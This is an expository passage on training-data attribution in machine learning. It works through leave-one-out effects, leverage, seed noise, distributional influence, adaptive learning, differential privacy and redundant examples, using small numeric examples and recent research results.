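A leave-one-out effect always includes the change in how much the remaining data contribute. One could divide the prediction of 5 into shares of 2/3, 4/3 and 3, a third of each of the values 2, 4 and 9. Leaving out 2 removes its share of 2/3, but also raises the weight of the other two values from a third to a half each, which adds about 2.17, so the prediction goes up by 1.5.

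Measuring loss gives different results again. Suppose the right answer is 4. The full model predicts 5 and the model without 9 predicts 3, so both have a squared error of 1. By this measurement 9 has no effect, although leaving it out moves the prediction furthest. The squared error is 2.25 without 4 and 6.25 without 2. For losses, the sign is usually reversed, so that the full model's loss is subtracted from the loss without the example. This gives effects of 1.25 for 4 and 5.25 for 2.

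Tailor and colleagues score a training example by how much more uncertain the model would be about its prediction without that example. In the version they use, which treats uncertainty as a bell curve, the score depends on the inputs of the training examples but not on their labels. The numbers 2, 4 and 9 would all score the same, since leaving out any of them reduces three observations to two.

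### Exact deletion in linear regression

Cook's algebraic shortcut for least squares is easiest to see in the earlier model with a single weight, w, and one stray point. Deleting a point subtracts its x·y from the top of the fraction that gives w, 34/39, and its x² from the bottom, and a few lines of algebra give the effect on w:

effect of point i on w = xᵢeᵢ / (S(1 − hᵢ))

S is the sum of x² over all the points, here 39. The residual eᵢ is the point's y minus the full model's prediction. The leverage hᵢ is xᵢ²/S, the point's share of the sum of squares.

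| Point | Leverage | Residual | Effect on w | Effect without the factor 1 − h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.03 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| (2, 4) | 0.10 | 2.26 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| (3, 6) | 0.23 | 3.38 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| (5, 1.2) | 0.64 | −3.16 | −1.13 | −0.41 |

The full line misses (3, 6) by more than it misses the stray point, but the stray point's effect is more than three times as large. The stray point pulls the line towards itself, which makes its own residual smaller. *TICDA* (2026) shows that deleting a point changes its residual from e to e/(1 − h). For the stray point, the residual changes from −3.16 to −8.8, which is the error of the line y = 2x at x = 5. The four effects on w add up to about −0.63, so effects don't always cancel as they do in the example of the mean.

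The formula has the same form when the model has several inputs. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, take the measurement to be the prediction at a new input. In the sign convention used here, the effect of example i is

Inf(zᵢ) = xₙₑᵥᵥᵀ N⁻¹ xᵢeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), with hᵢ = xᵢᵀ N⁻¹ xᵢ

Here each x is a list of numbers, and a matrix N replaces S. Its entries are the products of each pair of inputs, summed over all the examples. The calculation relies on the Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after one example's contribution is removed, without inverting the matrix again for each deletion. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026), on working out whether a given record was in a training set, uses the same formula. The mean is the simplest case, with every x equal to 1. The leverage of each number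 is then 1/3, and the effect of 9 is (4/3)/(2/3) = 2, as before.

Leverage doesn't depend on the y-values. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes it as a measure of whether a data point's inputs are outliers among the other inputs. In linear regression, the influence function leaves out the factor 1 − h, where h is the leverage, so it can identify the wrong example as the most important. Hu and colleagues show a small data set where the influence function ranks one point highest, but deleting a different point, the one with the highest leverage, changes the prediction most.

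In least squares, the average leverage is the number of coefficients divided by the number of examples. With 10 coefficients and 10,000 examples it is 0.001, so the correction is negligible for most examples. *TICDA* warns that the correction stops being negligible when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because leverages then approach one.

### How the scale changes the ranking

The earlier conflict between differences and ratios of probabilities also arises when choosing a scale for m. Suppose that leaving out page A lowers the probability of one answer from 0.30 to 0.28, while leaving out page B lowers the probability of a different answer from 0.002 to 0.0001. The difference is larger for page A (0.02 against 0.0019), but the ratio is far larger for page B (20 against about 1.07).

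A difference in log-probability is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it depends only on that ratio. On this scale, page A has an effect of about 0.07 and page B about 3.0.

Differences in probability are the better scale for estimating how often people will see an answer. If users ask each question 10,000 times, page A accounts for about 200 extra appearances of its answer, and page B for about 19. Ratios are better for finding where the model learned an obscure fact, because they show that the model nearly loses page B's fact without that page.

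The choice of scale matters here because the two pages affect different answers. For a single answer, switching between probability, log-probability and log-odds can't change the order of the pages. The full model's probability is the same in every comparison, so the page whose removal leaves the lowest probability has the largest effect on all three scales. The choice also matters when someone adds up a page's effects on a thousand test questions or averages over several training runs.

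*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* confirms this in an experiment with a simple classifier of clothing photos. The researchers calculated exactly how one training step on each example would change several measurements. The rankings of examples by loss and by a "soft margin" were identical, because each measurement can be converted into the other without changing the order. But the rankings changed significantly when the researchers measured the label's raw score, or its lead over the highest-scoring other label.

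A raw score can mislead because it doesn't account for the scores of the other answers. Suppose the full model scores "yes" at 4.1 and "no" at 3.4, and the model trained without one page scores them at 3.9 and 3.0. The page raised the score of "yes" by 0.2, but it raised the score of "no" by 0.4. So it narrowed the gap between them by 0.2 and made "yes" less likely. Both measurements of the page's effect on "yes" are correct, even though they have opposite signs.

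The same paper shows that a poor choice of measurement can make faulty training examples much harder to find. The researchers trained the language model Qwen3-8B on science questions after planting two kinds of fault, wrong answers and explanations that didn't match the question. They then used estimated effects to search for the faulty examples, and scored each search on a scale where 1 is perfect. Searches for wrong answers scored between 0.64 and 0.94 when they measured how strongly the model preferred an answer over its rivals, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when they measured the loss on the explanation. For the mismatched explanations, one method scored 0.60 with the explanation loss and 0.24 with the preference measure. The effects were estimated rather than found by retraining, but the reversal occurred with the same estimation methods, so the choice of measurement must explain much of it.

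The usual measurement is the loss on the text in question. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses it too, but also compares each training example's estimated influence on a correct sentence with its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one, such as "There are few cars" and the ungrammatical "There are all cars". A training example that only makes the word "cars" more likely should lower the loss on both sentences about equally. Subtracting one influence from the other mostly removes that effect, so the difference should have more to do with grammar.

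Barshan and colleagues rescale in another way, dividing an example's estimated effect on one prediction by its effect on the model as a whole, because outliers and mislabelled examples tend to affect all predictions. In one test they listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The lists contained 4,869 different images without the division and 26,430 with it. The images on the new lists were also more typical of their classes. The division may make for better explanations, but the result no longer measures the effect of leaving an example out. An outlier can fall down the list even if leaving it out would change the prediction the most.

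### What the second training run keeps

"The same training without z" can describe several different runs. In Lewis's closest worlds, the past stays as it was, but a training program can't always keep it the same. Suppose the program shuffles 1,000 examples and divides them into 100 batches of ten. If one example is missing, the program can leave a gap in that batch or move every later example up by one place, which changes all the later batches. Reusing the random seed doesn't solve this, because shuffling 999 examples can produce a completely different order from shuffling 1,000.

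*LoRIF* (2026) describes a test on GPT2-small, an early language model, that controlled the randomness in training. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all 1,024 training passages and 50 more with a different passage left out each time, for a total of 2,550 models. Within each seed, all runs had the same initial weights, the same shuffles and the same division into batches. The researchers also switched off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training.

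Deleting an example also means choosing when to stop training. If training makes a fixed number of passes through the data, a smaller set can mean fewer steps. If the number of steps is fixed, the model sees the remaining examples slightly more often. This choice doesn't matter for the mean of 2, 4 and 9, where training always finds the best value, but it may change the final weights of a network that stops early. Hu and colleagues point out that dividing the total loss by n or by n − 1 gives the same best weights. This fails if the training objective also includes a fixed penalty on large weights, because the divisor then affects the balance between the penalty and the data.

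The second run can start from the finished weights instead of from the beginning. When Koh and Liang checked their estimates on a neural network, they removed an example and continued training from those weights for 30,000 steps. This tests the effect of further training without the example, whereas the standard definition concerns a model that was never trained on it. If there is only one best set of weights, training from either starting point will eventually reach it. But a neural network might retain something it learned from the example before the removal.

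*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* offers some evidence that the length of the second run matters. In its clothing experiment, rankings based on five training steps were close to those based on one. When the model was instead allowed to settle at a new optimum after a tiny change in an example's weight, the resulting rankings were almost uncorrelated with the one-step rankings.

Replacing an example instead of deleting it, as in the experiment with the all-black image, avoids disturbing the batches. Koh and Liang also define this version, by moving weight from an example to an altered copy of it. But the effect then depends on the replacement. If 5 replaces 9 in the set 2, 4, 9, the prediction falls from 5 to about 3.67, so the effect is 1.33. If 0 replaces it, the prediction falls to 2 and the effect is 3. Deletion is equivalent to putting in 3, the mean of the other two numbers. Replacement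 suits questions about content, like the earlier one about moving Marie Curie's birth to Kraków. Deletion is the natural comparison for deciding whether the page should have been in the training set at all.

### A weight between inclusion and exclusion

A third option is to keep the example but reduce its weight in the loss. Barshan and colleagues give each example its own weight and treat a weight of zero as dropping the example. If the training code applies the weight at each step, the batches and their order don't have to change.

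Weights also allow an example to be partly included. Mlodozeniec and colleagues observe that an example is either in the training set or not, and that the "binary nature of this choice" makes the effect hard to analyse with gradients. They therefore introduce a number ε that runs from 0 (full inclusion) to 1/N (exclusion), where N is the number of examples. Methods that avoid retraining rely on the derivative with respect to such a weight.

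For the numbers 2, 4 and 9, let 9 have a weight of v and the others a weight of 1. The prediction is (6 + 9v)/(2 + v), which is 5 at full weight, 4.2 at half weight and 3 at zero. Removing the first half of the weight lowers the prediction by 0.8, and removing the second half lowers it by 1.2. Doubling the weight, equivalent to including 9 twice, raises the prediction by only 1. A small change in weight therefore doesn't produce a proportional share of the effect of deletion. In the clothing experiment, too, exact rankings by removal and by added weight diverged as the size of the change in weight varied.

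The weight v grades the cause (how much of the example is present), and m grades the effect (how much of the behaviour is present). The standard leave-one-out effect grades only the behaviour, because the example is either fully in or fully out. One can instead grade only the example. Suppose the behaviour is the yes-or-no "predicts more than 4", and the weight of 9 is gradually lowered. The model keeps predicting more than 4 until the weight falls to 0.4, when it predicts exactly 4. So the behaviour needs more than 40% of the example.

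That threshold measures something different from the leave-one-out effect of 2. If the behaviour were "predicts more than 3.3", it would last until the weight fell to about 0.1, but the leave-one-out effect would still be 2. The word "binary" is therefore ambiguous. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use it to describe whether the example is present, whereas in Lewis's test it describes whether the effect occurs.

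### When a learner's actions determine its later data

Removing one example can change the rest of the data, unlike in the cases so far, when a model learns from the results of its own actions. This happens in reinforcement learning, where a model tries actions and learns from the rewards, and in some later stages of language-model training. A model trained without one experience may act differently afterwards and so collect different data.

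Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two ways to handle this. In a replay, the altered learner goes through the later experiences exactly as the original learner recorded them. In what Rege calls recollection, the altered learner acts for itself and collects new data. The two methods give the same effect for a fixed training set, but Rege proves that they can give effects with opposite signs in adaptive learning.

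The proof uses a learner that chooses between two levers, and a simplified version shows why the signs can differ. In this version, both levers always give a reward, and a reward for an unlikely action causes a larger update than a reward for a likely one. The measurement is the final probability of pulling the left lever. The learner starts with a 1/4 chance of pulling left. It pulls left, and the reward raises that chance to 1/2. It then pulls again and updates with a learning rate of 1.5. A second pull on the left raises the probability to 0.953, and a pull on the right lowers it to 0.047. Each happens half the time, so the average is 0.5.

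If the first reward is instead given a weight of zero, the learner sees it but doesn't learn from it, and the chance of pulling left stays at 1/4. In a replay, this learner must repeat the original learner's second pull. A left pull was less likely for this learner, so it causes a larger update and raises the probability of pulling left to 0.993, while a right pull lowers it to 0.043. The original learner was equally likely to pull either lever, so the average is 0.518. Since this is higher than 0.5, the first reward seems to have slightly reduced the preference for the left lever, with an effect of −0.018.

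If the altered learner chooses its own pulls, however, it pulls left only a quarter of the time, and the average is 0.281. The effect of the first reward is then about +0.22. That reward made the learner favour the left lever, which led to more pulls and more rewards there, and a replay can't reproduce that.

Recollection is closer to Lewis's counterfactual, which changes one event and lets everything afterwards unfold. But even under recollection, a weight of zero doesn't erase the event. Suppose a customer-service model learns from its conversations, and one of its replies prompts a customer to come back the next day. If the reply has a weight of zero, the model doesn't learn from it, but the customer has still received it and may still come back. Deleting the conversation would also remove the customer's reason to return.

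Recollection normally requires running the environment again. Rege proves that no amount of replay can replace this in general, because replays contain no information about how the environment would respond to a changed learner. But if the learner affects its data only through its choice of actions, and the probabilities of those choices are known, one can reweight the recorded outcomes instead. In the lever example, the altered learner is half as likely as the original to pull left and 1.5 times as likely to pull right. Multiplying the replayed outcomes of left pulls by 0.5 and those of right pulls by 1.5 before averaging gives 0.281, the same as recollection.

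In Rege's two-lever model, the difference between replay and recollection also shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as neither action becomes almost certain. These results concern small changes in weight rather than complete removal, but they suggest that replay is a reasonable substitute when each experience changes the learner only slightly.

*RL-IF* (2026) reports a direct test in FrozenLake, a simple game often used in reinforcement-learning research. The researchers used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects of deleting experiences, and let the later data change as the learner changed. A method that accounts for such changes had an average correlation of 0.69 with the measured effects, compared with 0.54 and 0.46 for two other methods. The last two figures had standard errors of about 0.16, so the test doesn't clearly show that the first method is better.

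## Random training runs and the average effect of one example

The standard definition only works for a fixed seed, and changing the seed can noticeably change a model's results. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports pairs of image classifiers whose training differed only in the seed and whose test accuracy differed by more than one percentage point. Almost none of that gap reflected a real difference in quality. After 64 passes through the data, the classifier with the best score on one part of the test images wasn't above average on another part. So different seeds seem to produce networks that are about equally good but get different images right. This is a problem for attribution, which usually measures a model's behaviour on one photo or one answer rather than an average over thousands.

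Suppose that including an example raises the measurement by 0.1 standard deviations on average, where the standard deviation is the typical distance between a single run and the average over all seeds. If we train one model with the example and one without it, using unrelated seeds, and the results follow a bell curve, the model trained with the example will have the higher measurement only 53% of the time.

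### Comparing two distributions of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore compare distributions of models instead of single models. Let X be the measurement after training on the full set with a random seed, and Y the measurement after training without the example, also with a random seed. The example's distributional influence is the difference between the distributions of X and Y. They give three ways to calculate it:

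- Mean influence is E(X) − E(Y), the average of X minus the average of Y. This is the mean leave-one-out effect.
- Variance increase influence is Var(Y) − Var(X), which is positive if the measurement varies more from seed to seed without the example.
- Wasserstein influence is W₂(X, Y), roughly the distance one would have to move the values of X to turn their distribution into that of Y.

When the measurement is a single number and both sides have the same number of runs, the Wasserstein distance is easy to calculate. We sort each side's results, pair them in order from lowest to highest, and take the square root of the average squared difference within each pair.

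Suppose, for simplicity, that only five seeds exist, and that the measurement is the gap between a model's scores for "yes" and "no".

| Training set | Gaps, from lowest to highest | Mean influence | Variance increase | Wasserstein influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | – | – | – |
| Without page A | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Without page B | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

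Page B does not affect the average gap, but it affects the other two measures more than page A does. Without page B, the gap depends much more on the seed.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the same disagreement in a made-up regression task with one input. Removing the point x₃₀ changed the average prediction at a test input the most, but x₃₁ had the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing x₃₁ moved the average modestly but sharply increased the spread of predictions across runs.

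They also retrained networks on 20 random subsets of a training set and ranked the subsets by each kind of influence. One task was predicting the strength of concrete, and the other was recognising handwritten digits. The top tenth by size of mean influence shared 47% and 54% of its members with the top tenth by Wasserstein influence, but only 8% and 11% with the top tenth by variance influence. Two unrelated rankings would share 10% on average, so knowing which subsets shifted the mean most was almost no help in finding those that changed the variance most. These results are for groups of examples, but I see no reason why the rankings would agree better for single examples.

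The right measure of an example's effect depends on the purpose. A developer who wants training to give repeatable results should look at the variance. The mean is the natural choice for asking whether an example made an answer more likely, because the change in the mean shows the direction of the effect. The Wasserstein distance doesn't show direction, and an estimate of it from a limited number of runs is above zero even for an example that changes nothing.

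### How many runs an average needs

Averaging over seeds reduces the noise slowly. Suppose there are n independent runs with the example and n without it, and the standard deviation from seed to seed is σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). With 100 runs on each side, the standard error is 0.14σ, which is still larger than an effect of 0.1σ.

A common standard in experimental work is a 5% significance level with 80% power. At this level, an example with no average effect has a 5% chance of seeming to have one, and an effect of the assumed size has an 80% chance of detection. For this, the true effect has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which gives

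n = 2 × (2.80σ / effect)²

For an effect of 0.1σ, n is about 1,570 on each side, or 3,140 runs in total.

The same runs on the full set can serve as the comparison for every example, but each example needs its own runs with that example left out. Testing 1,000 examples this way would take about 1.57 million runs. Extra runs on the full set would make its average more precise, but even with an unlimited number of them, each example would still need about 785 runs of its own.

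The number of runs required also grows with the square of the ratio of noise to effect, so an effect half as large needs four times as many runs. In the earlier example of predicting a mean, each value's effect was roughly inversely proportional to the size of the training set. If the same held for a neural network and the seed noise stayed constant, a training set ten times as large would require 100 times as many runs per example, and each run would take longer.

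### Pairing runs on the same seed

A cheaper design trains both models on the same seed and subtracts their measurements, then averages these differences over many seeds. The average difference is still the mean leave-one-out effect, because pairing doesn't change either average. What changes is the noise. If ρ is the correlation between the paired measurements, the variance of their difference is

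Var(X − Y) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

The number of pairs needed is therefore 1 − ρ times the number of runs per side in the unpaired design, so pairing has no benefit when ρ is zero. For an effect of 0.1σ, the unpaired design needs 1,570 runs per side. The paired design needs 785 pairs if the correlation is 0.5, and 157 if it is 0.9.

Two runs with the same seed and nearly the same data can end up far apart, as Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) show in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied an image classifier partway through training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies further with identical batches and no other source of randomness. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to make the two copies reach different solutions. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) cites earlier work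 in which changing a single bit of the initial weights had a similar effect.

Kwok and colleagues detected the separation by mixing the final weights of the two copies in different proportions. If both copies had settled in the same region of low loss, the mixtures would also have had low loss, but their loss was much higher. Two networks can also differ only in the order of their neurons, so the researchers reordered the neurons to match, but this didn't remove the separation.

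The same small changes had much less effect when made after the first 0.5% of training. How far two runs diverge when one omits an example may therefore depend partly on how early the other run first uses it, which the seed determines. Pretrained networks were also orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, so pairing should work better for fine-tuning than for training from scratch. However, some language models became less stable in fine-tuning after longer pretraining.

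We can't infer ρ for any particular measurement from these experiments, because two networks can reach different solutions and still give nearly the same score to one photo. Before a large study, it would be worth training a few dozen pairs and calculating the correlation.

### How often an effect stands out

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested how often the effect of a single example stands out from the noise of training. They used tiny training sets so that they could examine every pair of training and test images. One task had 150 training images and 900 test images of three handwritten digits, giving 135,000 pairs. The other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos, giving 250,000 pairs.

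The researchers ran training ten times on the full training set, and ten times on each set with one image missing. They kept the last five saved versions of each network, which gave 50 models on each side of every comparison. In some experiments only the initial weights varied between runs, and in others only the composition of the batches. They measured each model's loss on the test image. For each pair of training and test images, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference in loss at least as large as the one observed if removing the training image had no average effect.

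| Images | What varied between runs | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Batches | 0.025 |
| Digits | Initial weights | 0.331 |
| Photos | Batches | 0.487 |
| Photos | Initial weights | 0.692 |

These results are for a small two-layer network. With fixed initial weights, almost every digit in the training set had a consistent effect on almost every test digit, but most of that consistency disappeared when the initial weights varied. The effects were also noisier in larger networks. When the batches varied, the average p-value on digits rose from 0.025 to 0.370 with a third layer, and to 0.786 for a vision transformer, a more complex type of network.

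The p-values are more trustworthy for comparing settings than as individual figures. If no image had any effect and the test worked as intended, they would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. The averages of 0.692 and 0.786 are higher than pure noise should produce. A likely reason is that the formula for the noise includes variation that pairing had already cancelled. The runs on both sides shared their initial weights, but the formula also counts differences between models with different seeds. The formula also treats all 2,500 possible differences between the 50 models on each side as if they were independent, which pushes the p-values down.

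Nguyen and colleagues found pairs with little noise in most of their experiments, though such pairs were rare. They recommend trusting attribution only for these. The advice is sensible, but a pair that stands out in one set of runs should be trusted only if it also stands out in a fresh set, because a well-calibrated test at the 5% level would flag about 6,750 of 135,000 pairs even if none had any effect.

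### Fifty removals in GPT2-small

The GPT2-small experiment in *LoRIF*, described earlier, is a larger test of paired seeds, with 50 removed passages, 50 seeds and 2,550 training runs. The researchers picked the passages at random before calculating any estimates, so the test covers ordinary passages and not just those that a method had ranked highly. They measured the loss on each of 487 validation passages, which the models had not trained on, and averaged every effect over the 50 seeds.

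They then compared these averages with predictions from LoRIF and an earlier method, LoGRA, both of which estimate the effects without retraining. For each of the 487 validation passages, they ranked the 50 removed passages by measured effect and by predicted effect, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none.

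Both methods clearly predict something about the average effects of single passages, which had been in doubt, but they are far from reliable for any particular passage. If effects and predictions follow bell curves, a method with a correlation of 0.40 puts two randomly chosen passages in the right order about 63% of the time. The correlations measure only how well a method orders passages, so a method could predict effects ten times too large and get the same score.

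The imperfect agreement could be the fault of the estimators or of noise that remains in the measured effects. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for separating the two:

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of seeds, and λ is the variance caused by the seed divided by the variance of the true average results. The derivation is for ordinary correlations, but the formula also holds approximately for rank correlations. For models trained on random subsets of the data, λ was typically 3.43 for CIFAR-10 photos and 0.39 for a language model. With five seeds, a λ of 3.43 reduces a correlation to 77% of its true value.

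Removing one passage changes a model much less than removing a whole random part of the data, so λ should be far larger for single removals. Suppose the true effects of the 50 passages have a standard deviation of 0.1σ. If runs that share a seed were uncorrelated, λ would be 100, and even a perfect estimator would score only 0.58 with 50 seeds. LoRIF's 0.40 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.69. If the correlation between runs were 0.9, λ would be 10, a perfect estimator would score 0.91, and LoRIF's true correlation would be only 0.43. LoRIF could therefore be a fairly good estimator or a mediocre one, depending on how noisy the measurements are.

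The paper gives 95% intervals of 0.385 to 0.408 for LoRIF and 0.353 to 0.377 for LoGRA, but these account only for uncertainty from the choice of the 487 validation passages. The same 2,550 models produced the losses on all of those passages, so an unusual training run affects many of them at once. The intervals also leave out uncertainty from the choice of which 50 passages to remove. The training set of 1,024 passages is a favourable case, because each passage makes up a larger share of the data than it would in ordinary pretraining.

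### Privacy guarantees as limits on the effect

Privacy researchers compare the same two distributions because, if a model behaves differently when one person's record is in its training set, an outsider may be able to tell that the record was there. *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (Ye, Borovykh and colleagues, 2023) defines leave-one-out distinguishability as the statistical distance between the distributions of a model's predictions with and without a record. When the distance is the difference between the two means, it is the mean leave-one-out effect. When the prediction concerns the removed record, the distance measures how much the model has memorised that record.

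Ye and colleagues measure leaks mainly with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over predictions from models trained with the record. Here p is the probability of a prediction with the record in the training set, and q is its probability without it. Unlike the difference in means, the divergence also detects a change in spread. For two bell curves of the same width whose centres are 0.1 standard deviations apart, it is 0.1²/2 = 0.005. An outsider who knew both curves exactly and saw one prediction from one model could guess with 52% accuracy whether the record was in the training set, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

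Ye and colleagues avoid most of the retraining by approximating neural networks with Gaussian processes, models whose predictions follow bell curves with a known formula. Their estimates agreed well with the differences they measured by training 4,500 networks, and took 40 minutes on graphics processors instead of 100 hours. In their image experiments, a model's prediction on a record gave the most information about whether that record was missing from the training data.

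Much larger experiments suggest that most single texts are hard to detect in a language model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters to study attacks that guess whether a text was in the training set. For a model with 140 million parameters, the attack recognised many of the training texts only about half the time, and its guesses about them could easily change with the seed. Some texts were easier to detect. Of the 1,000 that the attack rated most likely to be in the training set, 713 were. Texts that came up late in training also tended to be easier to detect. The seed determines the order of the texts, so it can also change an example's effect by changing when the example comes up.

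Differential privacy turns this comparison into a guarantee. A randomised training procedure is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every possible training set, adding or removing any one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. If an answer has an average probability of 0.010 without a page, including the page can't raise that average above about 0.011. The guarantee therefore limits the mean leave-one-out effect of every example on every answer, including effects that nobody has measured.

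But small measured effects for 50 examples don't establish a guarantee, because another example or question could show a much larger effect. Ye and colleagues also point out that the guarantee bounds the worst case, so it doesn't identify which records in a particular training set are most at risk.

*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) describes the same idea in terms of interventions. One of its definitions requires that the distribution of outputs change only slightly when someone sets a single data point to one value rather than another, while the population that supplies the data stays the same. This requirement captures the usual intuition behind differential privacy, but the paper shows that it is strictly weaker than differential privacy itself.

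Attribution and privacy are therefore in conflict. A training procedure with a strong privacy guarantee is designed to keep the effect of each example small, and the randomness that protects the people in the data also makes attribution harder. Ordinary seed noise can make a record hard to detect, but a guarantee requires a proof about the training procedure.

### Noisy or broken?

Several researchers have reported that estimated leave-one-out effects barely correlate with the results of retraining, and some concluded that the estimators don't work for neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". They argue that removing one example from a large training set shifts the distribution of models so slightly that a few training runs can't detect the shift, however good the estimator is.

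To test this, researchers trained a network to predict the strength of concrete, using 500 random seeds for the full training set and 500 for each of four sets with one example missing. The seeds for the full set were independent of those for the reduced sets. Across individual runs, the correlation between the predicted and actual measurements after removal was close to zero. When the researchers averaged over seeds before comparing, the correlation rose with the number of seeds and approached 0.9 with several hundred.

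We would expect this rise if noise had hidden a real effect. But the averages came from only four removals and a single test input, so the final correlation is based on four points. If the two quantities were unrelated and normally distributed, four points would still show a correlation of 0.9 or more one time in 20. The GPT2-small experiment is better evidence because it used 50 removals and 487 test passages, and it showed a much weaker correlation. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between average measured and average estimated effects in their main experiment on digits, though ten training runs with the example and ten without it may have been too few to reveal one.

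"Broken" could mean that the effect of one example isn't well defined or that the estimators fail to predict it. The mean leave-one-out effect is well defined for any training procedure whose measurements have an average, even if the effect is tiny and takes a lot of compute to measure, so the defence seems to me to succeed on this point. The evidence so far suggests that the estimators capture part of the average effect, but there is no agreement on how much.

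### When only one model exists

Averaging over seeds measures an example's effect across runs of a training procedure, but people often want to know about one particular model from a single run, such as the chatbot that gave them a false answer.

Nguyen and colleagues mention the option of treating the existing model as fixed and only the retrained ones as random. But this mixes the effect of the example with the effect of the original seed. In the earlier example with five seeds, suppose the deployed model is the one with a gap of 0.9. The average gap without page A is 0.6, so the difference is 0.3. Only 0.1 of that is the page's mean effect, and the other 0.2 arises because the original seed gave this model a larger gap than the average for its training set.

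A developer who has kept the seed and the order of the data could instead repeat the original run without the page. This comes closest to Lewis's nearest world, in which everything else stays as it was. The answer would be definite but possibly not very informative. If training is as unstable as Kwok and colleagues found, changing a single weight at the start might shift the measurement just as much as removing the page. The difference between the two runs would then have little to do with what was written on the page. The developer could check for this by making several such trivial changes and seeing whether removing the page has a larger effect.

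The effect in one run can easily have the opposite sign to the mean effect. Suppose an example raises the measurement by 0.1σ on average, runs with and without it on the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, and the differences between them follow a bell curve. Including the example then lowers the measurement for 46% of seeds. Similarly, a clinical trial can establish that a drug helps on average without establishing that it helped a particular patient.

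The mean effect is the right quantity for a developer choosing data for the next model, because the next seed is unknown. An average over seeds also fits fairly well with Lewis's later condition for causes that only change an effect's probability. But someone who wants to know why a particular model gave a particular answer can reasonably object that an average over models nobody trained doesn't explain that answer.

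With present estimators, the average may still be the better guide. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with different seeds and used estimated effects to choose 5,000 of the 50,000 training images to remove. They compared removing a separate set for each classifier, based on its own estimates, with removing the same set for all ten, based on the average of the estimates. In both cases, they retrained every classifier with its original seed. Removing the same set improved accuracy more, although the separate sets should have worked at least as well if the estimates had been accurate for each seed.

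## Redundant examples and the number of removals needed

Averaging over seeds can reveal a small effect, but more runs won't help if the effect is exactly zero. Removing an example can have zero effect even when the model's answer comes directly from that example, because another example would have produced the same answer.

A nearest-neighbour classifier shows the problem without any randomness. It stores its training images and gives a new photo the label of the closest stored image. Suppose two of the stored images are identical pictures of a cat, at a distance of 1 from the new photo. The others are a dog at a distance of 2, a second dog at 3 and a different cat at 4. The classifier labels the new photo "cat". The measurement is the distance to the nearest dog minus the distance to the nearest cat, which is positive whenever the label is "cat".

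| Left out | Nearest cat | Nearest dog | Measurement | Answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 1 | cat | – |
| Either copy | 1 | 2 | 1 | cat | 0 |
| Both copies | 4 | 2 | −2 | dog | 3 |
| The nearer dog | 1 | 3 | 2 | cat | −1 |

Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing both changes the answer. The nearer dog is the only image with a nonzero effect of its own, and it counted against "cat".

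In earlier examples, a graded measurement could detect an influence too small to change the answer, but it can't here, because the second copy completely replaces the first. If one of the two cats were slightly different, at a distance of 1.2, removing the closer one would lower the measurement from 1 to 0.8, an effect of 0.2. Removing the other would still have no effect, although removing both would still have an effect of 3. As Tailor and colleagues note, adding up the scores of single examples leaves out interactions of this kind.

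A whole training set can be redundant in this way. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) considers data that fall into groups of interchangeable examples, where the model needs only one example from each group. If every group has at least two members, every example has a leave-one-out value of zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows the same pattern in a toy data set of clustered points, where only the point that forms a cluster by itself has a nonzero value.

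*Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that leaving out an example removes only the information unique to it, because other examples still supply the rest. The paper concludes that leave-one-out measurements are biased. A result of zero for a fully redundant example is still correct if the question is only what deleting that example would change.

### Two rocks and one window

Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, discusses two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same moment, when either rock alone would have shattered it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient and none has a better claim than the others to have produced the effect. In preemption, only one of them produces it, as when Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives. The two identical cats overdetermine the answer, while a cat at a distance of 1 preempts one at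 1.2.

Schaffer uses "individualism" for the view that each throw causes the shattering, and "collectivism" for the view that only the two throws together cause it. Lewis's simple test leads to collectivism, because the window would still have broken if one throw had been removed, but not if both had. His chains of dependence don't change this result, because the shattering doesn't depend on either rock's flight alone.

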